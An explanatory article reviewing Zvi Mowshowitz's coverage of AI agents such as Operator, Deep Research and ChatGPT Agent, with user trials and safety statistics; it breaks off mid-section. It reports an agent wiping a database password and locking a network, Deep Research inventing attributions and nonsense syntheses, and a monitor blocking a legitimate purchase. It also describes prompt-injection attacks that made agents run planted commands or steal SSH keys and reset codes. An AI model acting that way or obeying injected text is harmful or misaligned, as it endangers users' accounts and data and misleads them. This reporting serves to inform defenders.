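# Zvi Mowshowitz on Operator, Deep Research and general-purpose AI agents

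## How Mowshowitz reviews AI agents

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that reviews new AI products soon after their release and argues that advanced AI is dangerous. Between October 2024 and July 2025 he covered several AI agents for non-programming work, including shopping, booking, research and office chores. Other writers draw on his verdicts. When Manus, a Chinese agent, set off an argument in March 2025, Wright and Echols (2025) quoted him when presenting the sceptics' side in *The real message from China's latest AI sensation* and called him a "prodigious AI watcher".

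An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes a series of actions toward it, such as searching, clicking or buying. Asked about Friday trains to Boston, a chatbot describes them, while an agent, if it works, buys the ticket. Both can use the same language model, but they differ in the software around it. Engineers call this software a scaffold, and it gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

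Mowshowitz covered five products and two public experiments:

- 22 October 2024: Anthropic's computer use, which lets the company's Claude model operate a desktop computer.
- January 2025: OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, meaning one that works websites as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.
- February 2025: OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, and which Lee (2025), in *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, put before specialists.
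- Late February 2025: Claude Plays Pokémon, a public attempt at a 1998 video game that Futurism covered while it was still going on.
- 6 March 2025, the date in ChinaTalk's *Manus*: Manus, which its makers billed as the first general-purpose agent.
- June 2025: Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in an office.
- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT Agent, which merges Operator and Deep Research.

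### The screenshot-and-click loop

Anthropic's computer use came first and shows the mechanism with the least packaging around it. As Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, explained on the day of release, Anthropic supplied only the model. The developer supplied the computer. Suppose the user wants a dinner reservation:

1. The developer's software sends Claude the request, along with a screenshot of whatever the machine is showing, say a restaurant's website.
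2. Claude works out what is on the screen: a calendar, a box for the number of guests, a button.
3. Claude picks one action and writes it as a tool call, a short command in a fixed format that tells the software to click, type or press a key.
4. The software carries out the command and takes a fresh screenshot.
5. Claude checks the new picture and chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats until a confirmation page appears or the model gives up.

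Clicking was awkward because Claude has to count how many pixels across and down the cursor must move to reach a button. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, training Claude to count them accurately was critical. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. This generality is attractive because developers don't have to build a special connection to each site first. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists navigating websites and completing multi-step processes among the new abilities.

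The loop also explains much of what goes wrong. Claude sees a series of stills, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook, so it misses a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. Its mistaken clicks also have real effects. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it left a coding task and started looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

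### His verdict on computer use

Mowshowitz reviewed the release in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*. ("3.5.1" is his label; Anthropic had upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing its number, which annoyed him.) He found it "super exciting" to let a model use a computer, but wrote that it should also frighten people, for both everyday and existential reasons. He thought the ability would be wonderful if it became safe and reliable, which he called "two huge ifs".

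Claude's computer use was nowhere near reliable yet. The review gives scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models use computers the way people do. Claude got 14.9% when it worked from screenshots alone and 22.0% when it had more steps to finish. The next-best system got 7.8%, or 7.7% in Anthropic's research post, and Mowshowitz put a typical human at about 75%. With screenshots alone, Claude nearly doubled the previous best score but still failed roughly six tasks in seven.

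As a potential user, Mowshowitz worried most about prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text on a web page or in a file as an instruction. Claude reads whatever is on the screen, so a stranger who controls a web page can give it instructions. In the review, he quotes a user, Reworr, who planted a system command on a site and sent the agent there, and the agent ran the command. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, whose team found a way on the first day to steal a user's SSH key, a file that unlocks other computers. Ladish said the damage scales with what the agent can access, whether that is your email or your whole computer.

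Anthropic told developers to start with low-risk tasks, but Amanda Askell, who works there, described giving Claude a complicated job, going to make tea and coming back to find it finished. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that even the company's safety-minded staff did not expect people to sit and watch Claude work.

Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic's early release was reasonable. Anthropic argued that it was better to encounter the problems while the model was too weak to do great harm, and he agreed that capable models were always going to use computers once somebody let them. He also thought a working demonstration might change some minds, because many people refuse to believe an AI can do something until it does it. He expected spammers and hackers to automate what they already did, and was only mildly concerned about anything worse.

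In the most useful trial in the review, a user called Nearcyan spent eight hours with the new model and got it to order lunch without help. This took a lot of coaxing because Anthropic had trained Claude to resist logging into accounts and buying things. The model was also expensive to run. Nearcyan used more than 2.5 million tokens, the units in which companies meter what a model reads and writes, in about fifteen minutes, mostly on screenshots. Nearcyan blamed the restrictions partly on fear of lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mainly wanted to stop people from hurting themselves with an unfinished product, though he conceded that he still wanted lunch.

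### Other people's trials

Mowshowitz's review reports no trial of his own, which is common in his coverage of agents. The table of contents of *We're in Deep Research* fairly represents his method. He starts with the developer's pitch, asks whether the product is safe, explains how it works, presents the rave reviews and then the more mixed ones, and near the end considers whether to pay for it.

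For the safety part of a review, Mowshowitz relies on the system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. If there isn't one, he asks the developer for it. When OpenAI released Deep Research without a card, he wrote to the company and published its formal reply. OpenAI said it had rated the underlying model a medium risk in internal testing and promised a card before the wider release.

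Mowshowitz had little hands-on experience with these agents, and he says so openly in his reviews. He had been too busy to test Operator thoroughly when he reviewed it. Deep Research was available only on OpenAI's $200-a-month plan, which he had not yet bought. He called that a mistake and blamed his backlog, though he had used Google's rival product. He made one serious attempt to use ChatGPT Agent, on a formatting job, and it failed. He also acknowledged that he had trouble finding uses for ChatGPT Agent partly because he lacked skill with it.

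Mowshowitz therefore reviews agents mostly by assessing other people's evidence. This lets him cover more uses in a product's first week than one reviewer could test, such as tax law, cancer cases and overcoats, and he prints the failures next to the successes. He also adjusts for who is talking. When a programmer who posts as Sully said it was faster to write a script than to watch Operator click around, Mowshowitz pointed out that Sully writes scripts far better than he does, and that he is himself well ahead of most ChatGPT users. When people complained within days that the upgraded Claude had lost something, he suspected they were judging too early, since users notice what has broken before they find what is new.

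Mowshowitz can't adjust for some problems with his sources. The people who post about an agent in its first week are enthusiasts, and nobody knows how many others tried it, were unimpressed and said nothing. Detail also gets lost when he summarizes other people's accounts. In the ChatGPT Agent review, he mentions in one line that the journalist Timothy Lee had the agent order a replacement light bulb from a photograph, with Lee's final approval. This is accurate but leaves out what using the agent was like. In Lee's own account, in Understanding AI, a security monitor kept getting in the agent's way, at one point on the grounds that Lee had never asked to buy a bulb or visit Amazon, though he had asked for exactly that.

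### The five-stage scale

In his Operator review, Mowshowitz proposed a five-stage scale meant to judge whether a tool is worth people's time, which benchmark scores don't settle. He doesn't give a separate example for each stage, but the weekly grocery order, which he discusses in the same review, can illustrate all five.

1. The tool does nothing, or does a little but is obviously not useful. You ask for groceries and the agent gets stuck on the shop's login page.
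2. You could use the tool, but it is easier not to. The agent fills the basket correctly in twenty-five minutes, with four questions along the way, and you could have done it in ten.
3. The tool is worthwhile for some tasks if you have put in the work. You have written down your brands and acceptable substitutes, you know it gets quantities of fruit wrong, and now it saves you time.
4. You see the benefit without putting in the work, and the benefits build from there. Someone who has never used an agent types "the usual, plus a birthday cake", it works, and next week they hand over the pharmacy order too.
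5. You can do things you couldn't do before, and "this changes everything". The agent checks every item at six shops each week and splits the order to get the best price, which no sane person would do by hand.

Throughout, Mowshowitz compares the agent with the user's next-best option, usually doing the job alone. An agent can therefore improve a great deal in the laboratory and stay at Stage 2 if the user can already do the job in only ten minutes. The same product can also be at different stages for different people. Mowshowitz placed Operator mostly at Stage 2, on the edge of Stage 3, and expected at least Stage 4 by the end of 2025, with the most attentive users possibly further along.

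One reader objected in the comments that Bixby, Samsung's phone assistant, had reached Stage 3 and was still useless. The complaint is fair, because the bar is low. A tool can be worthwhile for two or three tasks, after some effort, and people will still forget they have it. The scale also does not measure risk. An agent could save its owner an hour a week, which puts it comfortably at Stage 4, and then follow instructions on one malicious web page and do harm that outweighs all the time it saved. Mowshowitz covers risk separately, in the safety parts of his reviews, so the stage he gives a product is only part of his opinion of it.

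### "The worst it will ever be"

Mowshowitz opens his Operator review with the maxim "this is the worst it will ever be" and repeats it after setting out the scale. In the opening he adds that the tool will never again be so expensive or so hard to get, and later that its users will never again be so bad at using it.

This is sound advice for someone testing a new agent. Developers keep training their models and tend to fix faults like a cursor that lands a few pixels off, so a failed trial in January is a poor reason to ignore the product in December.

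The maxim implies that agents will improve, but not how quickly or how far away a useful version is. Mowshowitz holds that tools like Operator are "essentially useless except as fun toys" until they cross certain thresholds. If he is right, an agent can get better every month for years and still have almost no value to an ordinary user. An agent that fails four tasks in seven is much better than one that fails six in seven, but it is still too unreliable to send shopping. In his Operator review, Mowshowitz quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected many people to use an updated version for ordinary tasks within a year. He also reports the view of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that this would be more like a decade of agents. Mowshowitz sided with Cowen, but he needed reasons beyond the maxim, since it is consistent with both forecasts.

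The claim can also be false if taken literally. Nearcyan's shopping agents had worked better on the previous Claude, which was a weaker model but spent money more readily. A developer can make a tool safer but worse for a particular purpose. Websites can also block agents, and the people who write malicious pages get better at it.

Agents have so far moved in the right direction on prompt injection, the main fear in the computer use review. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called the company's Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said it was very hard to attack successfully. Agents have also become more useful. Fourteen months after computer use came out, Willison, a programmer and long-standing sceptic of browser agents, had Claude find a setting in the service that manages his website's traffic. Willison (2025) called it "a very positive experience",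 though he watched the agent "like a hawk" throughout.

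## User trials of Operator and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. It runs on the same loop of screenshots and clicks as Anthropic's computer use, but OpenAI also supplies the browser, so the user only has to type a request. OpenAI demonstrated it by requesting a table for two at seven o'clock at a restaurant called Beretta. No table was free at seven, so Operator offered 6:15 and 7:45 and waited for an answer. It also stops to ask for confirmation before a critical step that the user can't undo, such as completing the booking. Users can take over the mouse and keyboard at any time, and must do so to log in or enter payment details.

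### Operator's error rate

Mowshowitz's Operator review cites the system card's 13% error rate on standard tasks and 5% rate of serious errors, both of which fall by 90% when Operator asks for confirmation.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the model on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, such as purchases and email, with its safeguards off. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery. Because the test was small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%.

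OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the *risk* from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator is as likely as before to pick the wrong recipient for an email, but the user now sees the email before it goes out. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If it also asked before 92% of its mistakes, the user would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown to reduce the risk by 90%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it got the 90% figure, but the figure seems to apply to a user who reads every prompt.

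The early users Mowshowitz quotes complained more about slowness and inconvenience than about disasters. Sully, the programmer who preferred to write a script, said Operator often missed buttons by a few pixels and that taking control was clumsy because it meant switching between two screens. Sully used it once and put it aside. Operator failed to get the policy writer Dean Ball an Amtrak ticket, though others replied that they can't work Amtrak's website either. Olivia Moore had more success. Operator handled a bill from a photograph, leaving her to enter only the card details. It also booked her a restaurant, shown in a video that runs at four times normal speed, although Mowshowitz noticed that it seemed to settle the plan with her before checking for a free table.

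Operator's slowness would have mattered less if users could do something else while it worked. But on email sites OpenAI required them to keep the tab in view, and Operator paused if they looked away. Since it was also slower than a person, it saved them no time there. Mowshowitz thought small annoyances like these add up fast, which helps explain his Stage 2 rating, but he also took the complaints as a sign that the product was close to working.

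### Would you stop checking the groceries?

Dilber Washington, one of Tyler Cowen's readers, said he would not trust Operator to buy groceries. Mowshowitz replied that husbands, children and paid shoppers make mistakes too. You give Operator the list, let it fill the basket, and check it before you pay. After five correct baskets in a row, you might only glance at the total on the sixth, and by the eleventh or twentieth you aren't looking at all.

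People would probably behave like this, but five good baskets are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The author's own arithmetic below treats OpenAI's 13% as the chance of a faulty basket and assumes that orders are independent. The 13% is a rough estimate because the test mixed shopping with other jobs. The second row is for an agent ten times as reliable.

| Chance of a faulty basket | Five correct in a row | Ten in a row | Twenty in a row | Faulty baskets in a year of weekly orders |
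|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 25% | 6% | about 7 |
| 1.3% | 94% | 88% | 77% | fewer than 1 |

The worse agent has an even chance of getting every order right for five weeks. A shopper who starts with no idea which of the two agents they have should therefore be only about 65% confident that they have the good one after five correct baskets, but about 93% confident after twenty. It is reasonable for them to stop checking at the twentieth order, but the sixth is too early.

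Real orders aren't independent. If you buy the same things from the same shop every week, an agent that handled last week's order will probably handle this week's, so a streak of successes is better evidence than the table implies. If the shop then redesigns its checkout page, the streak becomes much weaker evidence.

Confirmations cut Operator's error rate by 90%, from 13% to 1.3%, only if the user catches the mistakes. The shopper Mowshowitz describes has stopped looking for them, so that shopper's error rate is still 13%. This may be tolerable for groceries, where a mistake usually means getting the wrong yoghurt, but it would be a bad idea to approve emails without checking them.

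A reader of the review objected to the checking itself. Filling a basket yourself is dull, but it spreads the decisions over the whole session and leaves you with little worry that something is wrong. Checking a finished basket means going through every item and quantity at once, which the reader thought was harder and less pleasant than doing the shopping. The objection seems exaggerated for ten staples but quite convincing for forty items with substitutions, so people will probably skip the check because they dislike it, long before they have good reason to trust the agent.

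There is some evidence of this from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts, and Techlicious reports that Anthropic connects this rate with "approval fatigue". The rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Still, by March 2026 Mowshowitz was predicting in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6* that some people would click yes automatically, and he told his readers not to. Anthropic now relies less on the user's attention. According to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company's browser agent can act without asking for approval at every step, while a separate classifier checks each action first.

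### ChatGPT Agent

When OpenAI combined Operator and Deep Research in ChatGPT Agent, it also added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Gmail. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's main scores:

- 68.9% on BrowseComp, which tests finding hard-to-find information on the web. Deep Research alone got 51.5%.
- 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work on which people get 71.3%.
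- 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines.
- 27.4% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He suspected that web search explained most of this one.

These scores are little guide to how well an agent runs errands, and Mowshowitz next asked what people would use ChatGPT Agent for. His best answer came from Aldo Cortesi, a user who had found Operator useless. ChatGPT Agent did comparison shopping that Cortesi would never have bothered to do, filled the cart, handed control back to him to enter his card details, and saved him $80. Mowshowitz liked this use because the user already has a default option to compare with the agent's. This also avoids much of the grocery problem, because if the agent finds the same item for less, the user can tell from the price whether the search was worth it.

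Other trials had mixed results. Timothy Lee, writing in Understanding AI, found the new agent dramatically better than Operator at buying groceries, though it still made mistakes. Another tester compared it to a reasonably good intern, and Mowshowitz said such an intern is pretty useful. Dominik Lukes called it a big improvement but "slow, slow, slow", and found its presentations ugly. He had no real need for it, and Mowshowitz said he was mostly in the same position.

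When Mowshowitz himself asked the agent to fix formatting across platforms, it tried several approaches, inserted elements in random places and fixed none of the problems, even with a template to copy. He tried to interrupt and correct it, but the interface didn't seem to work. He thought the agent was slow and took convoluted routes, but should be able to do a good deal in the right circumstances.

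Mowshowitz opened his review by calling ChatGPT Agent a substantial upgrade that people still had little use for, and near the end he called it "at least a modest improvement". The shift is understandable, since he had heard of few people using it for much. He finished by asking his readers what they would try.

### Logins and permissions

An agent that runs in its own browser starts without any saved logins. Alex West, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had to remember and type in a password, then confirm the login by email and again by phone. After that the agent stayed logged in for at least most of an hour. Mowshowitz thought the main practical nuisance for now was that agents had too little access, though he expected excessive access to be a problem later.

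Mowshowitz didn't think this was unique to AI. Amanda Askell of Anthropic had looked into hiring a personal assistant and noticed how little exists between someone who can act fully on your behalf, and could defraud you, and someone who can't do anything useful. As an example of too much access, Mowshowitz cited the programmer Steve Yegge, who let a coding agent work freely on his live systems. The agent wiped a database password and locked his network.

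Too much access also makes prompt injection more dangerous. In an example on OpenAI's help page, an agent looking for a restaurant reads a comment containing malicious instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another site. OpenAI had tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had all worked on earlier versions of the model. Of these, 23% worked on Operator, compared with 62% when it had no protections. When OpenAI (2025) gave Operator a newer model in May, the rate dropped only to 20%. A separate monitor, which pauses the agent when it detects a suspicious screen, caught 76 of 77 attempts.

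OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, up from 89% for the May version of Operator. But it resisted attacks that tried to make it fetch private data only 67% of the time, down from 75%. These tests left out the monitors, so they understate the safety of the whole product. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't steal what was in it. Lukes had listed the missing memory among the product's faults.

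Mowshowitz advised limiting what the agent can access, or letting it read only trusted sources. This is sound advice, but it rules out many of the jobs people want an agent for, such as finding a cheaper kettle, because they require reading unfamiliar websites. In October 2025 Willison still complained that the main defence in OpenAI's newest browser seemed to be relying on the user to watch it carefully at all times.

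### The precaution on biology

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the first model it had put in that category. A model meets the threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could, but switched on the safeguards anyway, including stricter refusals and always-on classifiers. Six months earlier, it had rated Operator "Low" for such risks.

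Mowshowitz thought this was exactly right. He wrote that you should use safeguards when you might need them, without waiting for proof that you do. He complained about people who conclude that a precaution was a mistake because nothing went wrong. One objection is that models only repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. Boaz Barak of OpenAI answered that this may have been true in 2024 but no longer was. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be attacker will also block some honest biologists. Mowshowitz doesn't weigh that drawback in the review, though he admits that outsiders can't easily tell how well the safeguards work.

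### The forecast for the end of 2025

Mowshowitz sided with Cowen and forecast Stage 4, where the benefits arrive without effort, but he limited the forecast to people who already used language models regularly. He expected a large portion of them to use agents often for ordinary tasks. He also thought it pretty unlikely that he would still be searching for flights in his usual way by the end of the year.

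Washington wanted to bet against Cowen. He argued that clicking through websites is inherently slow, and that for popular tasks a developer could write a much faster direct connection to the service. He also argued that the model would remain unpredictable, so people would trust it only with unimportant tasks, which most people can already do easily. He compared Operator to a life-size R2-D2 that fetches toast from the toaster every morning.

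Mowshowitz's own experience is the best evidence of who was right. In October 2025 he reviewed Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, in *Cloud Compute Atlas*. He had quickly concluded that ChatGPT Agent wasn't worthwhile, because of the delays and the need to watch it. He also had Anthropic's browser agent but "basically" never used it as an agent. It managed some transcription and a bit of spreadsheet work, but he found most other jobs easier to do himself, which is how he defines Stage 2.

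The same review includes an example that supports Washington. A user praised Atlas for finding the ten cheapest well-rated hotels near the centre of Paris. Mowshowitz pasted the same request into ordinary ChatGPT, which had a direct connection to Booking.com, and got the answer in 30 seconds.

Others who might have been early adopters had much the same experience. The blogger andersonbcdefg (2025), in *You probably don't need a browser agent*, described buying a Mac Mini for Claude to use and then failing to think of much for it to do, although the capabilities were "basically there". Willison's success with his website's settings, three days before Christmas, was his first with a browser agent. In February 2026, Whitwam (2026), in *We let Chrome's Auto Browse agent surf the web for us*, judged agents still too rough for anything important and OpenAI's Atlas agent modestly useful. The forecast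 was wrong for ordinary errands. Four enthusiasts and reviewers are a small sample, but they are the sort of people the forecast was about, and they should have been among the first to notice if Stage 4 had arrived.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT Agent and closed the Operator website, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI still offers agents, and the page directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer jobs and to a cloud browser for work on websites.

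### Uber's count and Meta's Muse

Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, reported figures that Uber's finance chief gave analysts on 4 November 2026. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 food deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive said agents had placed "maybe several hundred" orders with the company since they started up.

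Uber may be missing some agent orders, since an agent that logs in as the customer and clicks like a person could be hard to tell from one. But even if the true number were a hundred times higher, agents would account for fewer than one order in 6,000. Mowshowitz had expected delivery to be among the first things agents took over. Uber's chief executive explained the low number by pointing out that the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a car and 90 seconds to order food, which leaves little time for an agent to save.

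Meta's Muse is a more encouraging case. It launched in September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026), works through a chat window and runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, reported that it reached 10 million users in the US and Canada in about six weeks. More than a quarter of them, or at least 2.5 million people, used it daily, often to look for deals online, which is close to the use that saved Cortesi $80.

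Muse has the same problems as earlier agents. It can't access Amazon, Apple's services or several large banks, and Olson describes users "babysitting" it, for instance by confirming what is in the cart before they buy. *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*, from the payments publication PYMNTS, reports that Muse struggled with all three basic errands it was given. The testers blamed the credentials, the apps they had to connect one at a time, and a checkout that still failed, rather than Muse's reasoning.

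Mowshowitz returned to the subject in March 2026, when Anthropic let Claude control a user's whole desktop. He was happy for people to try it on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it. He thought a successful prompt injection on a computer with an ordinary browser and email could be about as bad as a stranger sitting down at the computer while it was unlocked, and he wouldn't count on permission requests to prevent it. He also wanted OpenAI to stop pushing Atlas.

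In the same post, Mowshowitz doubted that people would ever hand over everything to an agent. Dean Ball had predicted that the computer would come to "use itself". Mowshowitz thought this important but overstated, because using menus and shortcuts is often quicker than explaining what you want. He wrote that even with an excellent human assistant, he would still rather do many tasks himself.

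## Expert checks of Deep Research and the launch claims for Manus

Deep Research, which OpenAI released on 2 February 2025, takes a question, searches the web for anything from a few minutes to half an hour, and returns a long report with its sources. Mowshowitz reviewed it more favourably than Operator. His readers disagreed about it, and much of the disagreement seems to depend on who was able to spot the errors. Users usually notice Operator's mistakes, such as a delivery of the wrong yoghurt, but a mistake in a research report can go unnoticed because a false sentence looks just like a true one and may even have a citation.

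### Searching while reasoning

OpenAI built Deep Research from an early version of o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* describes training it by reinforcement learning on hard tasks that needed both browsing and reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. The model learned to plan a search, follow it over many steps and backtrack when a lead wasn't useful. It can also read files that the user uploads and write code to do calculations or draw charts.

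Google's Deep Research gathered its sources first, showed them to the user and then wrote the report. If a user asked for the average age at which American football kickers retire and those sources didn't give ages, Google's product had to write the report without them. OpenAI's model could detect partway through that they were missing, search for career records and calculate the average. Mowshowitz called this "a huge upgrade".

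Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI, went further, writing that agents had always become distracted over long tasks and stopped making progress, and that training the model to act during its chain of thought had fixed this. One of the trials in *We're in Deep Research* suggests that the problem was only partly fixed. Colin Fraser asked which player each basketball team would most likely choose to guard LeBron James. Deep Research put a lot of work into the question but often named players who had since left the team. Fraser thought a person would have made sure to get current rosters first. The model could look them up at any point, but it still had to recognize the need to do so.

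### Long reports and short questions

Mowshowitz concluded that Deep Research produces a lot of text, most of it accurate and with some real insights, but adds unimportant material "without noticing which is which". He found the same fault in Google's version, which was faster and generally weaker. He still considered Deep Research highly useful to people who knew how to use it.

Mowshowitz was most frustrated when he wanted one fact. Asking for the kickers' average retirement age, for example, gets an avalanche of prose instead of a number, at least by default. He often wants the answer to a specific question that he is asking for a particular reason. At the end of the review, he hoped the next version would be much more precise and give him "something focused".

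The padding matters because the user's time is now a bigger constraint than the price of computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised Deep Research as 50 cents of computing for $500 of value, and someone replied that the Chinese company DeepSeek would do it for five cents. Mowshowitz pointed out that the two prices are practically the same. If a report is really worth $500, the price matters less than the time and effort of working out what you want, writing a prompt that gets it, and reading the result. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, asked for a history of tabletop role-playing games and received 30 pages, about 10,000 words, which would take 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. One enthusiast expected to use up the month's 100 reports in about a day, and Mowshowitz wondered how anyone had time to read them all without having another model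 do it.

### Why experts' checks count for more

Several users praised Deep Research for summarizing fields they barely knew. Another user, Siebe, objected that they lacked the expertise to judge the summaries. A user called Ted tried Deep Research on a complex subfield he knew well and found that about 90% of the result was a coherent high-level summary of earlier work. The other 10% was total nonsense, which a non-expert couldn't have told from the rest. Mowshowitz thought this could make the tool both highly useful and highly dangerous, depending on the field and the user.

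Other people who tested it on their own subjects had mixed results:

- Abu El Banat rated it above the average graduate-student intern. It covered the basics and had two or three real insights, but it lacked the specialist knowledge to make good use of what it found. It also turned up sources that he hadn't known were public.
- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, asked for comments on a draft paper. Deep Research repeatedly attributed claims to him that he hadn't made.
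- Arthur B was happy with his first query and disappointed by the one on Tezos, a cryptocurrency project and the subject he knew best.
- Dean Ball had it compare state regulations and thought it did work that would have taken him a day or more.

Ted's 90% is one person's impression of one report, so it shouldn't be treated as an error rate. The pattern across these trials is more persuasive. Arthur B's experience is especially telling because he liked the tool less on subjects he knew better. He hoped this was due to poor data on Tezos rather than Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of noticing a newspaper's mistakes about your own field and then trusting it about everything else.

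Experts may still underrate the tool's usefulness because they have the least need for a summary of their own field. Abu El Banat found Deep Research "extremely helpful" on subjects where he was an amateur. Beginners can also give good evidence if something other than their own judgement tests the answer. A user called Carlos had Deep Research look for a wool overcoat, then went to the store and bought one. Mowshowitz thought shopping searches were a perfect use because a few omissions or invented details don't matter much if you check the product before you pay.

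Steve Sokolowski, who was suing a company, gave Deep Research his complaint and asked it to argue the other side's motion to dismiss. Its arguments were weak when it relied on Reddit and on simplified articles that lawyers write to attract clients. When it worked from the text of actual cases, the arguments seemed good enough to hold up before a judge, and one was exceptional. Mowshowitz answered that every internet user has to learn which sources to trust, and he expected rapid improvement.

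Better sources would help Sokolowski but wouldn't fix another failure, which a researcher who posts as Davidad described a month later. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #107*, Davidad said he found Deep Research useful when someone had probably written down the answer once or twice, in a PDF that was hard to find by keyword. When nobody had ever written it down, the model produced an exciting synthesis that turned out to be nonsense, instead of reporting that there was nothing to find. Beginners are the least likely to suspect this. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the best use is collecting information from many places on a subject where false versions are unlikely to be in circulation.

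### Ten minutes for two hours' work

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, estimated that Deep Research could "grind through" one to two hours of initial desk research in about ten minutes. He found it good for gaining basic familiarity with a question. He thought it would not replace even a research assistant at his institute, and that it added little for someone who already had the relevant papers and could steer OpenAI's o1-pro model through them. Mowshowitz described him as unimpressed, though on "a rather impressive curve".

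The saving is smaller than it sounds because a 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes to read. If the report replaces one to two hours of work, the user saves 20 to 80 minutes, minus the time spent checking citations. The wait for the report matters little if the user has other things to do. Mowshowitz says that five minutes and an hour are much the same to him once he has to come back later anyway.

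Altman said his "very approximate vibe" was that Deep Research could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world. Mowshowitz thought it could do at least 1% if used properly. But he would have said the same of o1-pro, or of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a little scaffolding, so he accepted the number but didn't think it was much of a milestone. People who answered a poll put the share between 0.1% and 1%.

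The share of valuable tasks that Deep Research can do depends heavily on what counts as a task, which nobody in this exchange settled. Finding twenty relevant papers and deciding which two of them matter are both valuable tasks, but Deep Research was bad at the second. It could therefore do a real share of the tasks in a research assistant's week and still be unable to hold the job, which is roughly what Wildeford reported.

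### Could it replace Wikipedia?

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Deep Research might be the beginning of the end for Wikipedia, and that he was fine with that. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, arguing that Wikipedia is highly reliable for most purposes and can be cited to other people. Everyone who looks something up sees the same article, whereas Deep Research's answer changes with the wording of the question. Wikipedia's editors have also cut the articles down to what is notable, which Deep Research does badly. Wikipedia is also a key part of models' training data, so a model that ended Wikipedia would damage one of its own sources.

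Brown replied that he expected models like this one to write articles in advance, so people could read stored copies instead of running a half-hour query every time they wanted to read about Abraham Lincoln. He said these articles would be better than Wikipedia's. This answers the complaints about speed and consistency, but it makes reliability more important, because a mistake in a stored article misleads everyone who reads it rather than a single user. Somebody would also have to find and fix the mistakes, as volunteers do for Wikipedia.

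Mowshowitz thought Deep Research was for questions that are too particular or not notable enough for Wikipedia to answer. He wrote that you would love to have a graduate research assistant, but you would never tell them to write you a Wikipedia article to read. He accepted that AI would eventually be able to write a better encyclopedia than people can, but he thought that by then it would also be better than people at every other intellectual task, and the fate of Wikipedia would be a minor concern.

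### Humanity's Last Exam

The main score OpenAI published for Deep Research at launch was 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 3,000 questions in over 100 subjects. GPT-4o had scored 3.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.3%. The journalist Kevin Roose noted that the best score had been 8.3% when he wrote about the exam ten days earlier.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned that the jump was partly an illusion because the exam's makers had chosen questions that the leading models of the day got wrong. A model released later could score much higher than those models without being any more capable. Mowshowitz added that the comparison was also unfair because Deep Research could browse the web and run code, but he still thought the jump was "quite big".

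Shlegeris's caution applies to comparisons between models from before the exam and models from after it. It explains much less of the progress among the later models, which have kept improving. ChatGPT Agent had passed 40% by July 2025, and the leading models scored far higher by late 2026. Altman said in February 2025 that the field would soon need another exam.

### Release without a system card

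OpenAI released Deep Research without a system card because at first only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it. The company tested models internally before any release, but considered itself obliged to publish safety information only when a model reached the cheaper Plus plan, the free plan or outside developers.

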